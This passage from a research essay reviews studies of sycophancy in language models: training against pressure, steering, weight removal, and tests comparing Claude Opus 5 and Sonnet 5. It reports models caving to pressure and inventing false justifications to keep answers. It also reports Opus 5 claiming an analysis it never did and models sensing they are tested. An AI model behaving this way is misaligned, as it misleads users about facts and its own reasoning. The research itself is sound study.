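| Right in the end | 354 | 348 |

The model gained 176 right answers by holding firm and lost 182 by ignoring the note, so the training left its total about the same. The result is worse if users object more selectively. If they pressed the model on only half of its right answers and still supplied the note for every wrong one, the untrained model would end with about 639 right answers and the trained model with about 510.

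The EX-FEVER results may overstate how much training reduced the model's use of evidence. Each claim is either true or false, so switching from a wrong answer always gives the right one. Before training, Llama-3.1 gave up nearly all its right answers under pressure, so it may also have corrected many mistakes just by switching, without using the note. Still, the trained model kept most of its wrong answers with the evidence in its context.

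Training on both kinds of pairs nearly removed this side effect. On EX-FEVER, it reduced caving by 26.4 points, compared with 32.9 for training on pressure alone, and neither correction rate fell. The side effect therefore came largely from training on pressure alone, not from making the model firmer.

### Results across the four models

Training to resist pressure lowered the cave rate of the two Llama models and Gemma on all four question sets. Ma and colleagues count any fall in either of the two correction rates, however small, as a trade-off, and they found one in nine of these 12 cases. Llama-3.2's result on PopQA counts because one correction rate fell by 1.2 points, although the other rose by 5.0. TruthfulQA has only 120 test questions, so Llama-3.1's fall of 3.0 points there amounts to about two answers.

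In five of the nine cases, a correction rate fell by more than 10 points. Four of these were the Llama models on EX-FEVER and AQuA. Before training, they caved on 87% to 97% of their right answers and corrected about 80% to 90% of their wrong ones after the note. The models were changing their answers in response to almost any message on these datasets, and training against pressure seems to have made them less likely to change answers in general. In the other four cases, no correction rate fell by more than 5.2 points.

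The three cases without a trade-off were Llama-3.1 on PopQA, Llama-3.2 on TruthfulQA, and Gemma on AQuA. Llama-3.2, for example, caved 21.3 points less on TruthfulQA and corrected 5.6 to 6.9 points more. So training a model only to resist pressure can make it firmer without making it less likely to accept corrections.

Training only to accept evidence raised at least one correction rate in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, but in seven of those the model also gave in to pressure more often. Training on both goals improved all three rates in nine of the 16 combinations and had mixed results in the other seven. One of those seven was Gemma on EX-FEVER, where the only loss was 0.5 points. On the same question set, Llama-3.2's correction rate after the note fell by 24.3 points, even though its training had included examples of accepting notes.

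Training Qwen3 to resist pressure made it cave more often on all four question sets, by 4.5 to 17.4 points, and training it on both goals did so on three. Ma and colleagues attribute the difficulty to its good starting point, since it had caved on only 6.1% of its right answers on PopQA and 3.9% on AQuA. That explains why it had little to gain but not why it got worse. A lack of examples can't explain it either, because Qwen3 had 1,006 training pairs about pressure, the most of any model.

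The training method may be part of the reason. The researchers also trained each model by supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone, following Wei and colleagues. This lowered Qwen3's caving on three question sets, though by only 0.3 points on one, and raised it by 10.8 points on AQuA. Across all four models, it produced trade-offs about as often as DPO. It had a milder effect on Llama-3.1 with EX-FEVER, where caving fell by 10.5 points and the correction rates fell by 9.5 and 9.9 points.

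The reference notes always supported the right answer, so a model could do well by trusting notes and doubting short objections, without judging the quality of the notes. The experiment therefore cannot show whether joint training teaches a model to weigh evidence or only to recognise the form it usually takes.

### Shared parts inside the models

To explain the trade-off, Ma and colleagues looked for the parts of each model that make it cave to pressure or correct its mistakes. They examined neurons, the smallest units of the calculation, and attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. They measured how much each part's activity changed when the follow-up message arrived, then multiplied that change by how strongly the part influences the choice between the right answer and a wrong one. They ranked the parts twice, once for pressure against right answers and once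 for evidence against wrong ones.

On TruthfulQA, the top 50 neurons for caving and the top 50 for correcting shared 32 to 45 neurons, depending on the model. Each model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, so two random sets of 50 would almost never share even one. To check whether the top-ranked parts affect the answers, the researchers ran the models on PopQA without a follow-up, but copied in the activity that the top 5,000 parts had shown when there was a follow-up. This reproduced 63% to 85% of the follow-up's effect, while copying random parts did almost nothing. As the researchers note, this shows that the parts matter for each behaviour separately, but doesn't show that the two behaviours share a mechanism.

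They then computed a direction for each behaviour, the average change in the model's internal state when the follow-up message arrived. The average cosine similarity between the two directions was between 0.40 and 0.84 for every model and question set, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Ma and colleagues conclude that pushing a model away from caving will tend to push it away from correcting too.

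This conclusion is plausible but goes further than the measurements. Both directions come from comparing conversations that have a second user message with ones that don't, so both include the effect of receiving any second message, even "Thank you". Using a neutral follow-up as the comparison would remove this shared effect, but the researchers did not do so. Lee found a similar cosine of 0.785 between directions for caving and correcting, but withdrew the measurement after randomly shuffled labels still gave 0.6 to 0.9. Ma and colleagues compare the overlap of neurons with chance but do not report a shuffled-label test for the directions.

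Neuron overlap also doesn't predict which models are hard to train. Gemma had the most shared neurons on every question set, yet joint training worked for it on three of the four. Qwen3 had the fewest on three sets and was the hardest to train. The directions match the training results somewhat better, since Qwen3's were most closely aligned on three sets.

### Steering a model away from sycophancy

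Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without training it. A researcher finds a direction in the model's internal state that separates two kinds of response, such as agreeing and disagreeing, and adds a multiple of it while the model runs. If the direction captured only deference to the user, steering could make the model less likely to cave to pressure without making it less likely to accept valid corrections.

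*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B on 25 topics, with the user taking one side of each topic in some conversations and the opposite side in others. When the prompt told the model to act as a friend in a casual chat, it agreed with whichever side the user took on seven topics, such as whether cats are better than dogs. Buchan subtracted the model's average internal state when it agreed from its average when it disagreed, then added the difference to its internal state as it answered.

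Steering cut agreement on those seven topics by 89%, but it also cut agreement with users who were right about well-established facts by 20%. For example, the steered model confirmed less often that the Earth is round or that astronauts landed on the Moon. A test that used only false statements about these facts would miss this, because the model rejected nearly all of them even before steering.

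The side effect was larger where there was little sycophancy to remove. With a neutral prompt, the model agreed with both sides of the same seven topics only 5% of the time. Steering at half strength lowered its agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%, compared with a drop of 3 points under the casual prompt. If a product applied this correction to every conversation, most of the side effect would occur in ordinary ones.

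Buchan found that the model's internal states differed between the two kinds of agreement, but that the steering direction overlapped with both about equally. These results come from one model and one simple way of computing a direction. Steering hardly worked on Mistral-7B, so Buchan could not repeat the comparison there.

The users in Buchan's test were not correcting the model, so the result bears on valid corrections only indirectly. Lee's steering experiment measured corrections directly. On Qwen3-4B, one setting reduced caving from 6.1% to zero, but it also reduced the correction rate from 13.8% to 1.5%, so accuracy did not change. Lee then steered the model only when a classifier predicted that its first answer was right. This raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points, whereas a perfect classifier would have raised it by 6.9. Selective steering is therefore limited by how well the model's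 internal state can be used to predict whether its answer is right.

Researchers report better results from three other attempts. Ma and colleagues subtracted from each of their two directions the part it shared with the other. On TruthfulQA, ten of 36 steering settings then raised both correction rates without increasing caving, up from five. Many of these gains amount to one or two questions, and the researchers call the exercise preliminary. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) describes steering Gemma and Qwen with directions that represent characters such as a sceptic or a judge. The resulting reductions in sycophancy were 68% and 98% as large as those from a direction built for the purpose, and the sceptic and judge directions introduced no errors on 16 factual questions. A test this small could easily miss a side effect the size of Buchan's.

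*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* describes a more targeted method. The model marks which words in the conversation are pressure and which are evidence, and the method then reduces its attention to the pressure and increases its attention to the evidence. Averaged over five models, this lowered the rate of following pressure by 18.8 points compared with the strongest alternative. When a user pushed a wrong answer while a document supported the right one, the models adopted the document's answer 5.5 points more often. The method depends on the model recognising evidence, which ChatGPT failed to do when it called genuine news reports fabrications.

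Crude methods still seem to change both behaviours together. Shapira and colleagues tried anti-sycophancy prompts and activation steering on open models, and found that models less swayed by a user's suggestion were also less swayed by a more credible source. The same was true of frontier models such as Claude Opus 5.

### Joint training since 2024

Later work confirms that training a model only to resist pressure is a bad idea. *Resist and Update* (2026) describes a model that, after such training, held firm in all 125 tests with new wordings of pressure but changed its answer in response to good evidence only 1% of the time. Adding training examples of accepting evidence helped, but the model showed signs of memorising templates.

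Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, rewarded models separately for resisting pressure and for responding to evidence. For each question, they wrote two sets of evidence that supported opposite answers, and recorded the model's response to each without pressure. They then added a user who claimed authority and always pushed the same answer. The model earned a reward for staying close to its earlier response to the same evidence, so a model that always gave one answer would lose reward when the evidence supported the other.

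All five models became less sensitive to pressure and more responsive to evidence after training. For Mistral-7B on factual questions, a score for how much its answers drifted under pressure fell from 0.049 to 0.032, while a score for how much they differed between opposing sets of evidence rose from 0.29 to 0.38. Another model computed these scores from the text of the answers, so they can't be converted into cave and correction rates. The evidence also came with the question, so the test didn't measure whether a model would correct a mistake it had already made.

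In *Resist, Update, Reject* (September 2026), Yang and Yeung argued that training models jointly to resist bare pressure and follow reliable sources usually omits a third case, an unreliable source that offers testimony. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on both goals with DPO, varying the weight on the second, and then tested it with a source whose stated accuracy was no better than a coin toss.

| Weight on following evidence | Resists pressure | Follows a reliable source | Rejects an unreliable source |
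|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 16% | 67% | 52% |
| 0 | 68% | 0% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 54% | 30% |
| 1 | 36% | 83% | 3% |
| 2 | 31% | 97% | 0% |

No weight produced a model that followed the reliable source and rejected the unreliable one. The training examples distinguished bare assertions from testimony but not reliable testimony from unreliable testimony, so the model could learn only how much to trust testimony in general. At the higher weights, it was worse at spotting an unreliable source than it was without training.

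Yang and Yeung then built examples in which the source states how often it is right, and the correct decision depends on that figure. Suppose a model is sure of its answer with probability *p*, and a source that is right with probability *r* supports the only alternative. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the model is right become

*p*(1 − *r*) to (1 − *p*)*r*,

so the model should switch when *r* is greater than *p*. A model that is 80% sure should keep its answer against a source with 70% accuracy and switch when the source has 90%.

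After DPO on these examples, the model made the right choice 84% of the time, up from 64%. It required a more reliable source when it was more confident in its own answer. It responded correctly every time to the reliable and unreliable sources from the earlier test, and it resisted bare pressure about 74% of the time. The same training worked on Llama-3.1-8B. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct responses alone failed, reaching only 50% accuracy, which suggests the model also needed examples of the wrong choice for contrast.

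This remedy has a weakness outside the laboratory. When the accuracy a source claimed for itself conflicted with an independent audit in the same conversation, the trained model followed the audit only 25% of the time, down from 46% before training. A manipulative user could exploit this by claiming to be right 95% of the time. An honest user who reports a new president will rarely state a percentage, and Yang and Yeung have not shown that the method works with ordinary text.

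### Whether room to reason would remove the trade-off

These results may depend on the models giving short replies. Lee found that caving to pressure and accepting valid corrections are no longer linked once models can finish their reasoning. If a short reply forces a model to fall back on a general tendency to change or keep its answer, training against pressure would make it change its answer less often, even when the user's correction is valid. With longer replies, the same training might reduce valid corrections much less.

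Ma and colleagues do not report how long the models' replies could be in their main experiments, or whether Qwen3's reasoning mode was on. In their steering tests, the models wrote no reply, and the researchers instead compared the probabilities that the models gave to the listed answers. Lee's steering results for Qwen3-4B also come from answers without reasoning. The objection is therefore strongest against the evidence on steering.

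The objection is weaker against the training results. On EX-FEVER, the note usually settles the claim with little reasoning. For example, one claim is that an American car and clean energy company in Austin makes the Tesla Model S, and according to the note, Tesla makes the car and is such a company. A model does not need 1,000 more words of reasoning to correct a wrong answer after reading this. The objection fits AQuA better, since its notes contain worked solutions that a model has to follow.

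When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues let their models argue in full sentences, training only to resist still reduced acceptance of right answers by 39 to 48 points. In one example, the question was who besides Geoff Hurst scored for England in the 1966 World Cup final. The other side correctly named Martin Peters and cited the match report. The model trained only to resist replied that Peters's goal was really an own goal by the German player Helmut Haller. It invented a reason to keep its answer, much as Gemini and ChatGPT did with genuine news.

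Mohsin and colleagues also found that, without safeguards, training made their models' replies short and evasive, averaging under 60 tokens after 400 steps. They prevented this by first training the models on evidence-based answers and by limiting how much later training could change them. A model that learns to give short replies when challenged would have less room to find its own mistakes.

Lee trained no models, so the result does not show that a model trained to resist pressure would become open to valid corrections again if allowed longer replies. The direct test would be to repeat Ma and colleagues' training with short and long replies to the same questions. Until someone does this, the large losses on EX-FEVER are best read as an example of what one-sided training can do to small models, and the better results of joint training suggest that developers can avoid much of that loss.

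## Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 under the same suggestions

The training experiments used small open models, so they don't show whether commercial assistants that resist users also tend to refuse evidence. In October 2026, Shapira and colleagues published a test of four commercial models: Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna from OpenAI. They suggested answers to each model and varied the source of the suggestion. When the suggestion came from the user, Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78%. When it came from a credible source, such as an expert or a textbook, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 therefore looks much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5, but it also responded much less to credible sources.

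### How the suggestions worked

The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU collection of exam questions. The researchers recorded each model's answer to a question on its own, then added a sentence endorsing a different answer and checked whether the model switched to it. In the simplest version, the user wrote "I believe the answer is" and named that answer. In other versions, the user attributed it to a friend, a professor, a textbook or several independent experts, or a lookup tool returned it.

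When a model had answered correctly, the suggested answer was wrong. To make the mistake tempting, the researchers suggested the wrong option that another model, Llama-3.3-70B, scored highest. The prompts told the models to reply with only the letter of an option, so a model could not check the suggestion unless it reasoned privately first.

### Which questions the averages cover

Each of the four percentages is an average over two equal groups of questions. In one group, the model had been right and the suggestion was wrong, so switching was a mistake. In the other, the model had been wrong and the suggestion was right, so switching was an improvement. A high average is therefore neither good nor bad in itself.

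Shapira and colleagues do not report the two groups separately for the commercial models, so they give no rate for warranted revisions, but the averages limit it. Opus 5 averaged 27% with a credible source, so its rates in the two groups must add up to 54%. It could have corrected 54% of its mistakes and given up none of its right answers, corrected none and given up 54%, or done each 27% of the time. The table applies the same reasoning to the other averages.

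| Who makes the suggestion | Opus 5, average | Opus 5, possible rate in each group | Sonnet 5, average | Sonnet 5, possible rate in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 21% | 0–42% | 78% | 56–100% |
| Credible source | 27% | 0–54% | 98% | 96–100% |

When a credible source gave the right answer, Sonnet 5 corrected at least 96% of its mistakes and Opus 5 at most 54%. As the researchers remarked, Opus 5 was less likely to change its answer even when it should have. But Sonnet 5 also gave up at least 96% of its right answers when a credible source endorsed a wrong one, so it seems to have hardly used its own knowledge.

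The averages for Opus 5 don't show whether it used good sources selectively. It may have corrected half of its mistakes and given up almost none of its right answers, which is what a developer would want. Or it may have done both about a quarter of the time, which would mean it was simply reluctant to change. There are separate results for the two groups for two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which moved about as far towards wrong suggestions from a reliable source as towards right ones. Opus 5 is much more capable, so it may be better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

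A suggestion from a professor or textbook moved Opus 5 only six points more than a user's bare opinion did. For Sonnet 5, the difference was 20 points. By this measure, Sonnet 5 distinguished more sharply between pressure and evidence, although it gave in to both.

The two models also got different questions wrong at first. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, and these are likely to be on harder questions or on questions with a faulty answer key. The right answer might therefore look less plausible to Opus 5 than to Sonnet 5, which would lower Opus 5's rate even if it is no more stubborn.

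### Which model would serve users better

Half of the suggestions in the test were right, but in real conversations the share depends on who makes them. The table shows how many of 100 final answers would be right if each model adopted right and wrong suggestions equally often, at its average rate, and if either the model's original answer or the suggestion were right in each case.

| Situation | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
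|---|---|---|
| Users' suggestions, 20 of 100 right | 67 | 33 |
| Credible sources' suggestions, 80 of 100 right | 36 | 79 |

With users who are usually mistaken, Opus 5 keeps 63 of its 80 correct answers but accepts only 4 of the 20 corrections. With reliable sources, Sonnet 5 accepts 78 of the 80 corrections, while Opus 5 accepts only about 22. Neither model is better in both situations. An ideal assistant would respond to users more like Opus 5 and to credible sources more like Sonnet 5.

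These numbers are illustrative, and assuming equal rates may be unfair to Opus 5. But they do show why a ranking by sycophancy alone would mislead a company choosing a model to answer questions from its own documents. The company might well prefer Sonnet 5 if the documents were right.

### Whether sycophancy is a bid for approval

Many researchers think language models are sycophantic because training on human preferences teaches them to seek the user's approval. Shapira and colleagues think this explanation overstates the user's role. They argue that models revise their answers in response to many kinds of information in their context, which is usually useful, and that sycophancy occurs when a model gives a user's unsupported claim more weight than it deserves.

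The main evidence is that the models adopted claims from a professor, a textbook or a tool far more often than claims from the user, although a model gains no approval by agreeing with a textbook. When the prompt said that a source had been right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, the models also adopted its answer more often as the figure rose.

In another test, the user and a source, such as a university professor, endorsed different wrong answers in the same prompt. The researchers then swapped them so that neither side benefited from having the more plausible answer. When the models changed their answer, they sided with the more trustworthy source more often than with the user, in many cases by a large margin. If sycophancy were the main cause of these changes, the models should have sided with the user more often.

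A model with this preference for sources could reject a user's valid correction in favor of an outdated but official-looking page in the conversation. The test can't measure how often this would happen, because both suggested answers were always wrong.

The models adopted an unsupported claim more often when the user stated it as their own than when the user attributed it to a friend or another person. This could be a sign of sycophancy, but it could also be reasonable, because a user who states a belief has presumably read the question, while a secondhand remark is weaker evidence.

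### The private grader

A model could also agree with the user's claim without being persuaded by it. To test this, Shapira and colleagues told the model either that the user would see its answer and could reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. In both cases, they told the model that its score depended only on factual correctness.

The researchers checked that the models understood and used these instructions. They asked the models who would receive the answer and had them choose between two ways of earning points. An option called RELAY gave 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, while SAFE gave 0.4 points in either case. A model that followed the instructions should choose RELAY when the user would see its response and SAFE when only the grader would. With other point values, SAFE was always best, which would reveal a model that simply chose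 RELAY whenever the user would see its response.

The user's wrong claim shifted the models' answers by a similar amount in both versions. The models therefore deferred to the user even when there was no approval to gain, which is good evidence that they weren't giving the user one answer while holding to another.

The result is weaker evidence about ordinary chats, where no instruction rules out approval as a goal. Both prompts told the model that pleasing the user would not affect its score, so the test may have removed the incentive to please from both versions. The result also doesn't show where the tendency came from. Training on human ratings could teach a model a general habit of adopting users' claims, which would persist even when there was nobody to please. Sycophancy could therefore work through misweighted updating and still come partly from training for approval.

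### What prompts against sycophancy did

The simplest way to make a model less sycophantic is to tell it not to be, and Shapira and colleagues tried two system prompts that do this. In the gentler one, they asked the model to avoid being overly agreeable and to consider whether a user's claim was correct before agreeing. In the firmer one, they told it to treat users' claims as hypotheses and added, "Do not change your answer merely because the user pushes back." Both prompts resemble instructions developers give their models.

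Neither prompt mentions experts, textbooks or tools. But when a prompt made a model adopt the user's answers less often, the model usually adopted a credible source's answers less often too. The two drops had a correlation of 0.87 across the commercial models and 0.90 across the open models, where the researchers also tried activation steering.

A correlation does not show how large the drops were. If every prompt cut agreement with users by 40 points and agreement with sources by 4 in one model, and by 20 and 2 in another, the correlation would be perfect even though agreement with sources fell only slightly. The correlation for the commercial models also rests on only eight pairs of drops, if each model contributed one pair per prompt.

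Except for the lookup tool, the credible sources appeared only in the user's message, as in "A professor who teaches this subject says the answer is C." A model told to doubt the user's claims could reasonably doubt that the professor said so. Part of the drop may therefore come from the model following that instruction. A source that the user cannot forge, such as a search result, might lose less influence.

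The results for the open models show another drawback. The table gives the share of answers that the user's influence changed, then the models' accuracy on ordinary questions where the user made no claim.

| Model and measure | No added prompt | Gentler prompt | Firmer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, changed by doubt or a wrong suggestion | 57.4% | 21.8% | 43.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, changed by a claimed reason | 89.7% | 79.2% | 89.5% |
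| Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on MMLU | 57.0% | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on trivia | 62.4% | 37.2% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, changed by doubt or a wrong suggestion | 51.3% | 48.3% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, changed by a claimed reason | 72.1% | 70.1% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on MMLU | 67.9% | 57.7% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on trivia | 39.6% | 22.4% | 20.4% |

The gentler prompt made Llama much harder to sway but lowered its scores by 21 points on MMLU and 25 on trivia. A developer who checked only for sycophancy would have thought the prompt a success. The prompts barely reduced Qwen's sycophancy but nearly halved its accuracy on trivia.

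The prompts did little against a user who claimed to have a reason. For example, the user wrote that an option followed from the key fact in the question, without saying what the fact was. Such a message is pressure presented as evidence, since it contains nothing to check. The firmer prompt had no useful effect on either model against these messages. A manipulative user could therefore get around it with one vague sentence, while an honest user with a credible source would be more likely to meet resistance.

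### Removing a thousand weights

Shapira and colleagues also looked inside Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for the cause of the link. They wanted to find a few weights (parameters learned in training) that supported sycophancy, set them to zero, and see what else changed.

For each weight, they estimated how much less likely the model's sycophantic answers would become without it, by multiplying the weight by the gradient of the model's error on those answers. They averaged this estimate over 512 examples in which the model had given in to a user to get the weight's sycophancy score. They made a similar estimate for 512 ordinary questions and instructions, and protected the weights that mattered most there. Then they removed the 1,000 remaining weights with the highest sycophancy scores, about one in ten million of the model's weights.

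None of the examples contained an expert, a reference work or a correct suggestion. If removing the weights also weakened the response to these, the two behaviours must share some mechanisms.

When the wording matched the examples, removing the weights cut the share of answers that users changed from 57.4% to 37.5% in Llama and from 51.3% to 29.4% in Qwen. When users challenged an answer the model had already given, in wording absent from the examples, the share fell from 84.7% to 48.6% in Llama. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect. The models' general accuracy changed little, although Qwen lost 3.6 points on MMLU.

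Both models also became less responsive to reliable sources. The table shows how far a suggestion moved the models towards the suggested answer, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that the model gives to an answer).

| Model | Suggestion | Before removal | After removal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Wrong answer from the user | 5.59 | 3.63 | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Right answer from a reliable source | 6.14 | 2.86 | 53% |
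| Qwen2.5-7B | Wrong answer from the user | 16.37 | 9.42 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Right answer from a reliable source | 24.86 | 18.72 | 25% |

A gain of 6.14 multiplies the odds by about 460, so a right answer that started at 10% would rise to about 98%. A gain of 2.86 multiplies them by about 17, which would raise the same answer to only 66%. In Llama, the removal harmed useful corrections more than it reduced sycophancy, while in Qwen it reduced sycophancy more than it harmed useful corrections. The trade-off is therefore not fixed, and a better choice of weights might improve it.

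The researchers then repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, with no user opinions. About 30% of the weights found in Qwen and 39% in Llama were the same as before. For comparison, repeating the original search with new examples gave overlaps of 70% and 85%, and a search based on plain factual recall gave about 1%. The two behaviours therefore share far more weights than expected by chance, but most of the weights differ, so it may be possible to reduce one behaviour without the other.

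The role of the shared weights is less clear. In all these tests, the suggestion named or cast doubt on one option in a multiple-choice question, so some of the shared weights might only help the model connect a mention of an option with its choice of letter. If so, they would matter less when a user corrects a model in ordinary prose.

Removing the weights did not consistently reduce flattery. Llama's and Qwen's scores for overly positive feedback on users' work stayed the same or rose on average, and their scores for validating users in personal matters hardly changed. Shapira and colleagues conclude that factual sycophancy may be a different behaviour from flattery. Their account of misweighted updating applies only to factual sycophancy, so approval could still better explain the praise GPT-4o gave its users in April 2025.

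### Anthropic's own measurements

Anthropic publishes a report called a system card with each major model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June, reports that Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. It also reports that Sonnet 5 was the strongest Claude model tested on MASK, which measures whether a model contradicts its stated belief when the user or the system prompt pushes it to. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, reports that on 904 prompts, Opus 5 contradicted its beliefs slightly more often than Sonnet 5.

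Shapira and colleagues found the reverse order, with Sonnet 5 adopting users' answers nearly four times as often. MASK tests whether a model will state something it believes is false, while a suggestion about an exam question might change what the model believes. Sonnet 5 could readily accept other people's answers to difficult questions and still be unwilling to say what it thinks is untrue. That fits the view that factual sycophancy is a failure of updating rather than honesty.

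The labels "sycophantic" for Sonnet 5 and "stubborn" for Opus 5 are too broad. People who tried Opus 5 before its release reported that it made overconfident claims, often followed by "theatrical retractions". Anthropic does not specify whether users' objections prompted the retractions, but a model that often retracts its claims isn't refusing every correction.

Suspicion seemed to prolong Gemini 3's refusals. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 mentioned that it might be in a test significantly more often than earlier models did, and people who tried it found it oversensitive to suspected attempts to plant instructions. Opus 5 mentioned being tested less often than Sonnet 5. If such suspicion explained which models reject suggestions, Sonnet 5 should have been more resistant than Opus 5.

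A model's internal states can also show suspicion that its replies don't mention. When Anthropic used a tool that translates these states into short descriptions, some of the descriptions labelled the user or the situation as manipulative, though the model's replies did not. Most of these cases came from staged tests, and the analysis covered an early version of Opus 5 in conversations already flagged as concerning, so the cases are too unrepresentative to explain the 27%.

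### Whether training explains the difference

Shapira and colleagues compared finished models, which can differ in many ways at once, so their results don't establish that training Opus 5 to be less sycophantic also made it resist experts. That explanation is possible, since training against pressure alone made small open models worse at accepting evidence.

Anthropic describes the training of the two models in almost the same words. Both descriptions list the training data as public information from the internet, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Anthropic then trained the models further, aiming to match the values in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should behave. Neither description mentions training against sycophancy or training to hold firm when users disagree, though Anthropic may have done either with one or both models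 without describing it.

Opus 5 may have been surer of its answers than Sonnet 5. If Opus 5 is 95% sure and Sonnet 5 is 80% sure in a choice between two answers, a source that is right 90% of the time should lead Sonnet 5 to switch answers but not Opus 5. Both models would then be responding correctly and treating evidence the same way.

This explanation works less well for the questions that Opus 5 first got wrong. A well-calibrated model would be less sure of its wrong answers than of its right ones, so it should accept most corrections from a credible source. Opus 5 corrected at most 54% of its wrong answers. Either it was too confident in many of its mistakes, or it trusted the sources less than the prompts suggested it should.

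Anthropic's evidence on Opus 5's confidence is mixed. Anthropic reviewed about 1.5 million training episodes and found that Opus 5 tended to state final answers more confidently than its reasoning supported. In one example, it guessed the answer to a visual puzzle in its private reasoning, then told the user that the answer followed from an analysis it had not done. This makes its stated confidence unreliable, but it doesn't show that Opus 5 is overconfident internally, because the answer was openly a guess in its reasoning. In a test of whether models check the documentation before running an unfamiliar command, Opus 5 was the most careful Claude model so far.

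On factual questions without web access, Opus 5 gave more right answers than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but also more wrong ones, because it declined fewer questions. The additional wrong answers give users more opportunities to make valid corrections.

Shapira and colleagues acknowledge the problem of confidence but argue that their system prompts avoid it, since adding a prompt to a single model leaves its initial confidence unchanged. The Llama results cast doubt on this, because the gentler prompt cut the model's MMLU accuracy by 21 points even without a suggestion. A prompt that changes a model's answers that much probably changes its confidence too, which could partly explain the drops in agreement with both users and sources.

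Removing weights is a cleaner comparison because general accuracy stayed almost the same, but the researchers could do this only with small open models. A direct test for Opus 5 would compare the released model with a copy from before Anthropic's fine-tuning, using the same questions and counting right and wrong suggestions separately. Outsiders cannot run this test because Anthropic does not publish such copies, but they could ask each released model for its probabilities, or sample its answers many times, and compare Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 only on questions where the two were equally confident. If the gap between the models on suggestions from credible sources disappeared, confidence would explain it. If the gap remained, Opus 5 would be giving evidence less weight than Sonnet 5 does, but this would not show which part of its training was responsible.
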